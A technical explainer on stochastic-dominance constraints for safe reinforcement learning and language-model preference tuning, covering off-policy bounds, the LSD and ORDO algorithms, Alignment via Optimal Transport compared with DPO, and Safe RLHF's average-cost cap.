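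Adding the two half-widths compares the worst case for one policy with the best case for the other, the same problem that Petrik and colleagues found in the usual safety test. A single band around the difference would reduce the necessary gap to roughly 0.06 when the two distributions are close. That helps in the middle but not at the ends, where both distribution functions approach 0 or 1 and the gap between them shrinks to zero. This is consistent with the result of del Barrio and colleagues that no test can usefully confirm strict dominance from samples without further assumptions.

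Dominance is easier to certify when returns can take only a few values. If an episode can only succeed or fail, the new policy dominates when its failure rate is no higher than the reference's. Observed failure rates of 10% for the new policy and 20% for the reference would then be far enough apart to certify dominance.

### Reweighting a log instead of running the policy

A developer who has only the reference policy's log has to estimate F by importance weighting. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) extends this method from the mean to the whole distribution. Its estimate of F(z) adds up the weights of the logged episodes with returns at or below z and divides by the total number of episodes. The estimate is unbiased at every z, but it can exceed 1, which a true distribution function cannot.

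The constant-width band no longer applies, because each episode now raises the estimate by a different amount and the increases need not add up to 1. Chandak and colleagues instead choose several thresholds, which they call key points, and compute a confidence interval at each, dividing the error rate δ among the intervals. A distribution function never decreases, so a lower bound at one key point also holds everywhere to its right, and an upper bound holds everywhere to its left. Joining these bounds gives a band around the whole function. The band yields bounds on the mean, every quantile and CVaR that all hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

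They tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a recommender system and a grid, running each experiment 30 times. The bounds on the mean were competitive with earlier ones designed for the mean alone. Bounds on CVaR and the variance needed more data to tighten than bounds on the median, because they depend more on the tails. The complete distribution functions they show are based on about 95,000 logged episodes. A resampling version of the method gave much tighter bounds but without the guarantee.

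The weights are the main obstacle for long episodes, since their variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Suppose the reference chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and the learned policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight is 1.04 for one step and 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, for the episode. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of episodes by this figure, so 1,000 logged episodes are about as informative as 20 episodes run with the learned policy. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average squared weight would be about 2.8 million. SPIBB reduces the problem somewhat, because the ratio is exactly 1 for any action whose probability it copies from the reference.

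Estimates from logged data are least reliable for rare failures. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the learned policy and 1 in 100,000 under the reference. A log of 1,000 episodes from the reference policy has a 99% chance of containing no such disaster, in which case the estimated probability is zero. If the log contains one, that episode gets a weight of 100 and the estimate is 0.1, which is a hundred times too high. The estimate is unbiased because these errors cancel on average across many logs, but this helps little when a developer has only one. Running the learned policy itself for 1,000 episodes would have a 63% chance of producing at least one disaster.

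All of this assumes that conditions stay the same after deployment. If the distribution function could shift by up to ε at any threshold, Chandak and colleagues widen the band by ε on each side. If both policies' distributions could shift by up to 0.02, the gap of 0.086 for direct samples becomes 0.126.

### Constraints on CVaR, quantiles and chosen thresholds

A developer could require less than full dominance, for example only that the average return over the worst 5% of episodes (the CVaR at 5%) not fall. The band gives a lower bound on this CVaR, but with 1,000 direct episodes the bound depends mostly on the assumed lowest possible return. The upper edge of the learned policy's band allows a probability of 0.043 at that return, which is 86% of the worst 5%. If returns can go down to −100 and every observed return was 20, the lower bound would still be about −83. Second-order dominance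 requires comparing CVaR at every fraction, including the smallest, so the same band cannot certify it either.

Other methods build such constraints into training. In *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and Weng (2021) train a network to predict the quantiles of future rewards and costs, and use these to limit CVaR, variance or the probability of reaching a bad state. A logarithmic term in the training objective falls steeply as the policy approaches a limit. The limits are fixed numbers and the policy learns by interacting with the environment, so the method does not establish whether logged data can show that the learned policy is safer than the reference. Chandak and colleagues left using their bounds for policy improvement to future work.

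Constraints on expected cost remain the most common approach, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026). A well-chosen expected cost can still describe part of the tail. In the Seldonian test of Thomas and colleagues, let the score be −1 when an episode's return is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Then g equals F(z) − G(z), and the constraint g ≤ 0 is the dominance condition at z. Tests at five thresholds, each with an error rate of 1%, would all be correct with a probability of at least 95%.

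A test at a threshold chosen in advance can certify dominance further into the tail than the constant-width band, because estimates of small probabilities vary less than estimates of probabilities near one half. In the example with normal returns, about 23 of the reference's 1,000 episodes would score 80 or less, compared with one or two of the learned policy's. That difference is enough to certify dominance at 80, well below the band's limit of 87. At a threshold of 70, the expected counts are between one and two for the reference and almost zero for the learned policy, so 1,000 episodes are too few to distinguish the policies.

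## Can each training step be made to dominate the last?

The older way to train under a dominance requirement is to fix the benchmark in advance. Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, do this for a process that runs indefinitely instead of in episodes. (A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) They look for the policy with the highest long-run average reward among those whose distribution of per-step rewards second-order dominates a chosen random variable. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. The average reward and the expected shortfall at any target are both linear in these shares, so a linear program can find the best policy. The constraint limits how much the reward varies from step to step within one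 long run, but not how much the total varies from run to run, which is what the return distributions in the earlier sections describe.

### The objection to a fixed benchmark

Cen and colleagues object that a fixed benchmark does not distinguish between two passing policies with equal means. Suppose the benchmark returns 0 or 6 with equal chance. The policies {3, 5} and {0, 8} from the first section both pass the second-order test, and a learner that maximizes the mean may settle on {0, 8} even though {3, 5} dominates it.

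The objection is correct, but the learner can easily fix the problem by breaking ties in the mean with any increasing and strictly concave utility function. No policy with a different return distribution can then second-order dominate the selected one. Such a policy would also satisfy the dominance constraint against the benchmark, have at least as high a mean and win any tie-break, so the learner would have selected it instead.

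Another obstacle was the amount of computation required. Cen and colleagues note that it typically grew quadratically in older solvers, and that *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (2022) reduced this to nearly linear growth for a fixed benchmark. They reuse that paper's solver in an algorithm whose benchmark changes.

### Beating the incumbent by a margin

The algorithm is called Learning with Stochastic Dominance, or LSD. It compares each candidate with the incumbent, which is the policy that training most recently accepted. For second-order dominance, the comparison uses the gap

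Ω(X, Y) = max over η in [a, b] of [F₂(X; η) − F₂(Y; η)],

where X is the candidate's return, Y is the incumbent's, and F₂(X; η) is the expected shortfall of X below the target η. The developer chooses the interval [a, b]. A positive gap means that the candidate has a larger shortfall than the incumbent at some target in the interval. A negative gap means that it has a smaller shortfall at all of them, by at least the size of the gap.

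| Target | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of candidate {3, 5} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Shortfall of incumbent {0, 8} | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |

The same candidate wins by a margin of 1 over the interval from 2 to 6, where the gap is −1, but its gap over the interval from 0 to 8 is 0.

The gap can also be written in terms of utility. Spread some weights that add up to 1 over the targets in [a, b], and let u(x) be the weighted average of the shortfalls of a return x below those targets. Then

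Ω(X, Y) = max over u of {E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)]},

where the maximum runs over all ways of spreading the weights. Cen and colleagues call u a utility function, but it is larger for worse returns, so it works as a penalty. Its negative is the utility function of a risk-averse overseer. The gap is therefore the verdict of whichever overseer in this family is least favourable to the candidate. It is enough to consider overseers who put all their weight on one target, since an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them.

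Training proceeds in two nested loops:

1. Copy the incumbent to make a candidate.
2. Run N episodes with each policy and find the penalty under which the candidate compares worst.
3. Adjust the candidate to lower its expected penalty.
4. If the estimated gap is now −ε/2 or less, where ε is a tolerance set in advance, make the candidate the new incumbent and go back to step 1. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

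If a set number of adjustments produces no acceptable candidate, training stops and the incumbent is the final policy.

Step 3 modifies REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an episode's actions more likely in proportion to the episode's return. LSD instead makes them less likely in proportion to the episode's penalty. With all the weight on a target of 4, an episode that returns 1 has a penalty of 3, and an episode that returns 6 has none. Repeated updates reduce the probability of the shortfalls that currently make the candidate look worst.

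### What the convergence theorem covers

Cen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, training ends at a policy that no other policy in the class beats by more than ε at every target in [a, b]. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of adjustments grows in proportion to 1/ε², the same rate as ordinary subgradient methods on nonsmooth convex problems. A single pass through the inner loop can take that many adjustments, but the total grows no faster because the early passes are shorter. A pass with m replacements still to come needs only about 1/(m²ε²) adjustments, and the sum of 1/m² is finite.

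Each comparison also needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε multiplies the total number of episodes by about 16. The constants are large too. If returns lie between −1 and 1, [a, b] = [−1, 1] and ε = 0.1, the paper's error bound requires about 3.2 million episodes from each policy to make a single comparison accurate to ε/4 with 95% confidence. Much of that number comes from the bound being loose, since the constant-width bands from the previous section would need about 56,000 episodes.

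The theorem does not extend to reinforcement learning. Its proof relies on the gap being convex in the model's parameters, which Cen and colleagues establish only when those parameters do not affect the sampling probabilities. Portfolio choice, for example, meets this condition because the market's behaviour does not depend on how an investor divides the money. But in reinforcement learning, changing the policy changes which episodes occur, so the inner loop may get stuck and fail even though a much better policy exists.

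The guarantee on accepted steps is more reliable because it depends on comparing two samples of returns, and the error bound for that comparison does not require convexity. If every estimate is within ε/4 of the truth, a candidate with an estimated gap of −ε/2 has a true gap of −ε/4 or less. Given enough fresh episodes, a developer could therefore trust each replacement without trusting that training stopped in the right place. To save computation, Cen and colleagues suggest drawing the incumbent's returns from a store of earlier iterations, but then the candidate is no longer compared with a single well-defined policy.

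### The cliff experiment

Cen and colleagues tested the method on a modified version of CliffWalking, a small grid in which an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, falling gives −1, and either ends the episode. Each move may go in a random direction. The short route runs near the edge. A detour is safer but takes longer, and discounting reduces the value of the delayed reward. The researchers tuned the randomness and the discount factor so that both routes had similar expected returns.

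As intended, the LSD policy avoided risk without giving up mean return. Its mean return was 0.484, compared with 0.479 for the REINFORCE policy. It also had a consistently lower expected shortfall across the targets plotted, and it fell less often.

This is modest evidence, because the task was tuned so that caution would reduce the return very little. The paper also doesn't report the spread across training runs for this task. It compares only the final policies of two methods, so the experiment does not show how reliably each accepted policy beat its predecessor. First-order dominance would probably have been impossible, since a successful walk along the short route earns more after discounting than a successful detour.

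### How gains and violations add up

If every policy in a sequence exactly dominates the one before it, the last policy dominates the first. Write F₀ for the distribution function of the first policy's return, F₁ for the next, and so on up to F_T. Dominance at each step means that, at every threshold z,

F_T(z) ≤ F_{T−1}(z) ≤ … ≤ F₁(z) ≤ F₀(z).

The same argument works for second-order dominance with expected shortfalls in place of distribution functions. The developer never has to compare the final policy with the original.

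Suppose instead that each step may violate dominance by up to e, so that F_{t+1}(z) ≤ F_t(z) + e at every threshold. Adding up T of these inequalities gives

F_T(z) ≤ F₀(z) + Te.

Over T updates that each stay within a tolerance of e, the total violation can reach Te. Suppose the original policy always returns 10, and each update adds one percentage point to the probability of returning 0 while raising the other returns by 2%. Each update stays within a tolerance of e = 0.01 and raises the mean. After 20 updates, the mean has risen from 10 to about 11.9, but one episode in five returns 0. The same arithmetic applies when a company replaces a deployed system release by release.

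The developer can prevent this in two simple ways. One is to divide a total tolerance among the planned steps, so that 20 steps with a total of 0.01 get 0.0005 each, although differences that small are hard to detect from samples. The other is to keep a sample of the original policy's returns and test every candidate against that sample as well as against the incumbent.

LSD avoids the problem by requiring a margin instead of allowing a violation. Cen and colleagues show that the gap obeys a triangle inequality, Ω(X, Z) ≤ Ω(X, Y) + Ω(Y, Z), so margins add up just as violations do. After T replacements, the expected shortfall is at least Tε/4 below the original policy's at every target in [a, b]. Test errors can also accumulate, so the proof divides the error rate δ among all the comparisons that training might make.

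Requiring exact dominance at each step has its own drawback, because the requirement tightens as training goes on. Suppose the original policy returns 0 or 4 with equal chance, and the first update produces a policy that returns 2 or 4 with equal chance. A policy equally likely to return 1 or 10 dominates the original and has a mean of 5.5, but it does not dominate the updated policy, whose mean is 3. It would still be allowed if the benchmark stayed fixed at the original policy, but when the benchmark moves, the final policy depends on which improvements training finds first.

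### Returns below a

Limiting the comparison to [a, b] leaves part of the lower tail unchecked. The first-order version limits how often returns fall to a or below, but not how far below a they fall. With a = 0, a candidate that returns −1,000 in 1% of episodes could replace an incumbent that returns −1 in 1% of episodes.

The second-order version is better because the expected shortfall at a reflects how far returns fall below a, but it limits only the average. Suppose the incumbent has a 1% chance of returning −1, the candidate has a 0.001% chance of returning −1,000, and both return 10 otherwise. Both have an expected shortfall of 0.01 at a target of 0. The candidate's is no larger at any target above 0, so its gap is not positive. However, the candidate does not second-order dominate the incumbent over the whole range of returns, because its worst return is lower.

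This problem is easy to avoid with a fixed benchmark. Haskell and Jain choose [a, b] to contain every value the benchmark can take. The benchmark then has no shortfall at a, so a passing policy has none either, which means it never falls below a.

LSD cannot use this solution. If the incumbent never returns less than a, its shortfall at a is zero, and no candidate can reduce it by the required margin. The table above shows this problem at a target of 0. Cen and colleagues give this problem as one reason for restricting the interval, along with ease of computation. Every replacement must lower the shortfall at a by at least ε/4, so the number of replacements cannot exceed 4/ε times the original policy's shortfall at a. Lowering a therefore checks more of the tail but ends training sooner.

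The final guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Any policy whose expected shortfall at a is less than ε satisfies it, since no other policy can reduce that shortfall by ε. With a = 0, a policy that always returns 0 would qualify even if another policy always returned 100.

### Several rewards at once

*Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman et al., 2026) extends the moving reference to returns with several components, such as separate scores for speed and safety. Its algorithm, Orthant Dominance Policy Optimization (ORDO), sets a threshold for each score and considers the probability that every score is at or below its threshold. In the first-order case, one policy dominates another if its joint probability is no higher than the other's at every combination of thresholds. Higher orders integrate the joint probability,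 as expected shortfall does for a single score.

ORDO trains a candidate to reduce its largest violation against the incumbent. The integrated functions have kinks where a score meets its threshold, and Kaya and colleagues smooth them to make the gradients more stable. Under some regularity assumptions, they show that training reaches an "ε-almost non-dominated" policy, meaning that no policy in the class improves on it by more than ε.

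Improvement here refers to the worst-case gap, so the certificate rules out only rivals that are better by more than ε at every combination of thresholds compared. It does not rule out a rival that is far better at nearly all of them and slightly worse at one. It also does not show that the final policy dominates its rivals, that its average scores are close to the best available, or that it dominates the policy from which training began. Whether it dominates that starting policy depends on the conditions each update had to satisfy.

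This form of dominance also lacks the main attraction of first-order dominance for a single return, which is that everyone who prefers higher scores agrees on the better policy. Suppose policy A scores (0, 0) or (1, 1) with equal chance and policy B scores (0, 1) or (1, 0) with equal chance. B dominates A in ORDO's sense because B never scores 0 on both, and the two policies are equal at every other combination of thresholds. But an overseer who needs both scores to be 1 would choose A, which achieves this half the time, over B, which never does. This overseer still counts as preferring higher scores, because their utility never falls when a score rises.

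## How does fine-tuning by optimal transport make chosen responses dominate rejected ones?

The training methods in the previous section run the policies and compare their returns. Developers of language models often train on a fixed set of human preference data instead, in which each entry contains a prompt, a response that people chose and a response that they rejected. Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT), a method by Melnyk and colleagues, makes dominance the training objective for such data. It generalizes a simpler method that handles each pair of responses separately.

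### DPO as a constraint on each pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method by Rafailov and colleagues, fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the policy that best trades off reward against KL divergence from the reference. That policy takes the reference's probability of each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

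r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the learned policy, β is the weight on the KL divergence, and Z(x) is the rescaling factor for that prompt. The first term is β times the response's log ratio, which is positive if the response is more likely under the learned policy than under the reference.

DPO assumes that people choose one response over another with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in reward and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. If s₊ is the log ratio of the chosen response and s₋ that of the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

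log(1 + e^(−β(s₊ − s₋))).

Melnyk and colleagues interpret this loss as a soft version of the constraint s₊ ≥ s₋ for every pair. Equivalently, the constraint requires the learned policy to favour the chosen response over the rejected one at least as strongly as the reference does.

Melnyk and colleagues compare AOT with DPO and two related methods. One is identity preference optimization (IPO), which addresses DPO's tendency to overfit when preferences are deterministic, as described in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). If people always choose the same response, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so nothing in the loss limits the gap. IPO instead penalizes the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target.

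The other is Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each response. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) gives its formula. KTO takes the difference between each log ratio and a baseline, the KL divergence of the learned policy from the reference, and passes it through an S-shaped function. It weights good and bad responses separately, following the finding in behavioural economics that people weigh gains and losses differently.

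### AOT as a constraint on distributions

AOT replaces DPO's constraint on each pair with a constraint on whole distributions. It has two forms.

The unpaired form compares the log ratios of chosen and rejected responses. It requires that

log(π(Y₊|X₊) / π_ref(Y₊|X₊)) dominates log(π(Y₋|X₋) / π_ref(Y₋|X₋)),

where (X₊, Y₊) is a random prompt with a chosen response and (X₋, Y₋) is a random prompt with a rejected one. The prompts can differ, so a developer can use this form with one pile of good responses and another of bad ones.

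The paired form needs both responses to each prompt. It measures how strongly a model favours the chosen response, and requires that

log(π(Y₊|X) / π(Y₋|X)) dominates log(π_ref(Y₊|X) / π_ref(Y₋|X)).

Suppose a dataset has four pairs with the following log ratios.

| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

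The first pair is in the wrong order, so it breaks DPO's constraint. We check the unpaired form of AOT by sorting each column separately.

| Position | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Highest | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Every gap is now positive, so the chosen log ratios dominate the rejected ones even though the model still gets the first pair wrong. The comparison pools the prompts, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another.

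Melnyk and colleagues motivate AOT by arguing that pairwise methods do not imply a preference at the level of distributions. That is true of a model that satisfies DPO's constraint on most pairs but not all. If a model satisfied it on every pair, the pairs would form a coupling in which the chosen response never has the lower log ratio, so the distribution of chosen log ratios would dominate the rejected one. The same argument covers AOT's paired form. Where paired data exist, AOT therefore imposes a weaker constraint than DPO. That could be an advantage if some labels are wrong, because training need not force every mislabelled pair into the recorded order.

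The unpaired form also loses part of DPO's justification. In DPO, Z(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, but sorting matches responses that answer different prompts. Suppose β is 1 and log Z(x) is 0 for one prompt and 3 for another. If a chosen response to the first prompt has a log ratio of 1, its implied reward is 1. If a rejected response to the second prompt has a log ratio of 0, its implied reward is 3. The chosen response therefore has the higher log ratio but the lower implied reward. The paired form avoids this problem because each margin compares responses to the same prompt.

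### From quantile gaps to sorting

To train a model, AOT needs a number to reduce. Let U be the quantity that should dominate and V the one it should dominate. In the unpaired form these are the chosen and rejected log ratios, and in the paired form they are the learned policy's margins and the reference's. AOT applies a penalty h to the gap at each quantile and averages the results:

L = ∫₀¹ h(Q_U(p) − Q_V(p)) dp.

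A count of failing quantiles provides no gradient to train on, so Melnyk and colleagues use convex penalties, whose slope never decreases as the gap grows.

Optimal transport comes in through a theorem from a textbook by Santambrogio. Suppose that matching a value u with a value v costs h(u − v). For any convex h,

L = min over couplings of E[h(U − V)],

and the quantile coupling from the first section achieves the minimum. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) accordingly presents AOT as a one-dimensional transport problem that relaxes dominance.

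The example shows why sorting gives the matching with the lowest total penalty. Pairs 1 and 3 have gaps of −0.1 and 0.5. If we exchange their rejected responses, the gaps become 0.2 and 0.2. The sum is still 0.4, but the gaps are closer together, which never increases the total when the penalty is convex. Any matching that is out of order contains two pairs that allow such an exchange, and repeating the step leads to the sorted order, which takes only one exchange in this example.

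For two samples of n values, the loss is then the average of h(u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎), where u₍ᵢ₎ and v₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values in each list. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of preference data and compute the log ratios or margins.
2. Sort the two lists.
3. Apply the penalty to the gap at each position and take the average.
4. Adjust the model to lower that average, holding the matching fixed.

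The next step sorts again because the adjustment may have changed the order. Melnyk and colleagues also tried a smoothed sort, which lets the gradient account for changes in the order. It made little difference, with AlpacaEval scores of 44.3 against 43.8 for the paired form and 48.4 against 49.2 for the unpaired form.

Small batches make AOT stricter and closer to DPO. With a single preference pair in the batch, there is nothing to sort, and both forms of AOT with the logistic loss are identical to DPO. If we split the example into two batches, with pairs 1 and 2 in the first, the sorted gaps in that batch are 0.3 and −0.1, and the violation remains. Averaged over random batches, the loss is never below the loss from sorting the full dataset, because the batch matchings together form one coupling of the full data.

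### The penalty and its scale

Melnyk and colleagues tested three penalties on a gap t:

- The logistic penalty, log(1 + e^(−βt)), never reaches zero, so training keeps widening gaps that are already positive.
- The squared hinge is (β − t)² when t is below β and zero otherwise, so training stops once the gap reaches β.
- The least-squares penalty, (β − t)², also charges for gaps larger than β.

The logistic penalty gave the best AlpacaEval scores. All three penalties used β = 0.01, but β does not play the same role in all three. For the squared hinge and least squares, β is the target gap between log ratios, and a gap of 0.01 makes one likelihood ratio only about 1% larger than the other. For the logistic penalty, β sets the scale on which the curve bends, so training still has a substantial incentive to widen a gap of 100. The difference in scores may therefore reflect the size of the margin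 more than the shape of the penalty.

The scale also determines whether sorting matters. The gaps in the example add up to 1.0 both before and after sorting, so a straight-line penalty would give the same loss. With a logistic penalty and β = 1, the average loss is 0.582 for the original pairs and 0.576 after sorting. With β = 0.01, the two losses differ by less than a millionth, because the curve is almost straight over gaps this small. Real log ratios are much larger, since they add up over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. The plots published by Melnyk and colleagues have an axis marked from −1,000 to 0, and the curve does bend over that range.

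### How fast the violation shrinks with more data

Melnyk and colleagues also prove a bound on how well AOT generalizes from a sample. Let the trained policy be the one with the lowest loss on n samples. On the full distribution, its expected loss exceeds that of the best policy in the class by at most a constant times n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves the bound. The result needs several assumptions:

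- The penalty is convex, bounded and limited in slope.
- All log ratios or margins lie within a fixed range, which developers can enforce by clamping the model's outputs.
- Log ratios change smoothly with the model's parameters, at a limited rate, and the parameters stay in a bounded region.

If some policy in the class also satisfies dominance exactly, and the penalty is a squared hinge with no margin, then the violation itself shrinks towards zero at this rate. But the reference already has zero violation under that penalty, so this bound does not show that training improves on the reference.

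The theorem also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. In the proof, one term grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. With millions of trainable parameters and 60,000 preference pairs, the bound is too loose to be informative.

### The 2024 experiments

In the main experiment, Melnyk and colleagues fine-tuned Merlinite-7B, a version of the Mistral-7B language model already trained to follow instructions, on UltraFeedback, a set of more than 60,000 preference pairs. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. They used GPT-4 as the judge for the main results, and Llama-3-70B, which was cheaper, for four repeated rounds of training and evaluation.

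| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 48.1 ± 0.35 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 46.8 ± 1.48 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 45.7 ± 1.56 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 39.2 ± 2.35 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 33.8 ± 1.23 |
| Merlinite-7B before training | 17.1 | 28.8 |

Both judges ranked the methods in the same order, but some of the differences are uncertain given the variation across repeated runs. The paired form of AOT beat IPO by 1.1 points, less than one standard deviation of either method. The unpaired form did best, with a clearer lead of 2.4 points over IPO and almost 9 over DPO, even though it ignores which responses answer the same prompt.

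The methods scored about the same on six other benchmarks, which cover science questions, common sense, truthfulness and arithmetic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, all five scored between 62.8 and 63.1. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, KTO scored 53.9 and unpaired AOT scored 51.8, the lowest of the five, though both improved on the original model's 45.2. AOT's advantage was therefore mostly in how a judge rated its open-ended answers.

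The pattern held for four other base models with Llama-3-70B as the judge. On OpenHermes, for example, the two forms of AOT scored 24.4 and 22.5, compared with 17.9 for DPO. AOT's advantage was smaller on Llama-3-8B, where unpaired AOT scored 35.8, paired AOT 33.6 and IPO 33.2.

To test training without pairs, Melnyk and colleagues used two datasets with ratings of each response for qualities such as safety and helpfulness. They added up each response's ratings and labelled it chosen if the total was above the median and rejected if it was below. Only AOT and KTO could use these data. On BeaverTails, AOT raised the truthfulness score from 42.0 to 56.3, while KTO raised it only to 43.5. On HelpSteer, AOT scored 45.6 and KTO scored 45.0.

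In further experiments, AlpacaEval scores rose with batch size, up to the limit of 35 samples per processor. Melnyk and colleagues prove that the bias in AOT's gradients disappears as the batch grows, which explains the rise more closely than the n^(−1/2) rate they say it agrees with. That rate concerns the total amount of training data. Scores also tended to fall as β increased, for both AOT and the other methods. The best results came with the lowest β, which lets the learned policy move furthest from the reference.

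### Later comparisons and software

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) found a smaller advantage in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, which compared 16 methods of training Llama-3-8B. The model wrote ten responses to each of about 9,000 prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the chosen and rejected ones. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for response length, AOT scored 28.55, DPO 27.91, IPO 25.02 and the original model 22.92. AOT tied for sixth place, behind two variants of DPO designed for noisy labels, which scored 28.62 and 28.66. Li and colleagues' proposed method scored highest, at 29.64.

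This comparison may understate what AOT can do, because Li and colleagues tuned the general settings on DPO and then applied them to most of the other methods. They also used batches of 128 across four processors, so each processor had at most 32 pairs to sort. Even so, AOT led DPO by only 0.6 points here, compared with 3.9 in the GPT-4 results for Merlinite. Both studies used small, old models, so neither shows how AOT would compare on current ones.

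Li and colleagues' own method also uses optimal transport, but to match the tokens of a chosen response with similar tokens in the rejected one. It gives more weight to tokens that both responses share. *PLOT* (2026) uses transport to measure the distance between the model's output distribution and a target distribution of preferred outputs. Neither method requires one distribution to dominate another.

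AOT is easy to try because at least two training libraries, TRL and EasyDeL, include it. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for the open-source TRL, lists both forms as options and advises larger batches on each processor. The trainer expects every example to contain a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so developers who store chosen and rejected responses separately may have to rearrange them first. EasyDeL also offers two AOT losses. These sources don't show how many developers use the method.

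### The reference already satisfies both constraints

Before training, the learned policy is a copy of the reference, so it satisfies both constraints with equality. The margin in the loss makes the policy change. Every gap starts at zero, where the logistic loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones, well beyond what dominance requires. Melnyk and colleagues accordingly describe AOT's advantage over DPO and KTO on held-out pairs as a wider gap at every percentile.

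A low loss does not guarantee dominance either. Suppose β is 1 and the gap is −1 over the lowest tenth of quantiles and 10 everywhere else. The average loss is about 0.13, roughly four fifths below its starting value, but dominance now fails at the bottom of the distribution, even though the starting policy satisfied the constraint. A developer who cares about the constraint should therefore check the sorted gaps directly.

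### Likelihoods in the dataset and responses the model writes

Both constraints cover only responses in the dataset, so a deployed model's responses can get worse even while the constraints hold. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, one of which is not in the dataset.

| Response | Quality | Reference's probability | Learned policy's probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
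| Chosen | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.39 |
| Rejected | 4 | 0.4 | 0.01 | −3.69 |
| Not in the dataset | 0 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.49 |

The chosen response has a higher log ratio than the rejected one, and the learned policy is ten times as likely to produce it, whereas the reference was equally likely to produce either. Both forms of AOT accept this policy, and so does DPO. Yet the average quality of the model's responses has dropped from 5.6 to 1.04. At each quality threshold from 0 up to 10, the reference is more likely than the learned policy to exceed it, so the reference dominates the learned policy.

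The example exaggerates a common effect. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely, not chosen ones more likely. The axis in Melnyk and colleagues' plots runs from −1,000 to 0, which suggests that AOT also made many chosen responses less likely than under the reference. That probability has to go to other responses, and the loss function does not directly control which ones. In the Merlinite experiments, the judge preferred the trained model's answers more often, so the outcome was good on average. But a win rate does not measure how bad the losing answers were, and dominance should offer protection in the lower tail.

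To find out whether the learned policy's responses dominate the reference's, a developer has to generate responses with both, score them by some measure of quality other than the log ratio, and compare the two distributions of scores. Log ratios can't show this, because a high log ratio means that the learned policy writes a response more often than the reference does. On any single prompt, the learned policy's responses therefore always dominate by that measure, even if they are worse. In the table, the worst of the three responses has the highest log ratio, 1.49, because the learned policy writes it 89% of the time and the reference 20%.

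## How can a safety constraint require less harm than the reference at every quantile?

AOT's constraints cover only responses in a dataset, but a constraint on harm has to cover the responses the model itself writes. The simplest version caps the average harm, and a more recent method tries to constrain its whole distribution.

### Safe RLHF caps the average cost

Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a complete, well-organized answer, and another refuses and explains the legal risks. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) ask annotators to rank such responses separately for helpfulness and harm. The annotators can rank the complete answer as more helpful and the refusal as less harmful, without deciding which quality matters more.

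Dai and colleagues fit a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a cost model to the harm rankings. Rankings only provide information about differences between costs, since adding 5 to every cost would leave the rankings unchanged. To fix the zero point, annotators also label each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Extra terms in the cost model's loss push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

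Ideally, no response would ever have a positive cost. Dai and colleagues start from that constraint but consider it hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, because it covers every response the model might give. They replace it with a constraint on the average:

maximize E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where r is the reward, c is the cost and τ is a cap that the developer chooses. As in ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the learned policy close to the reference.

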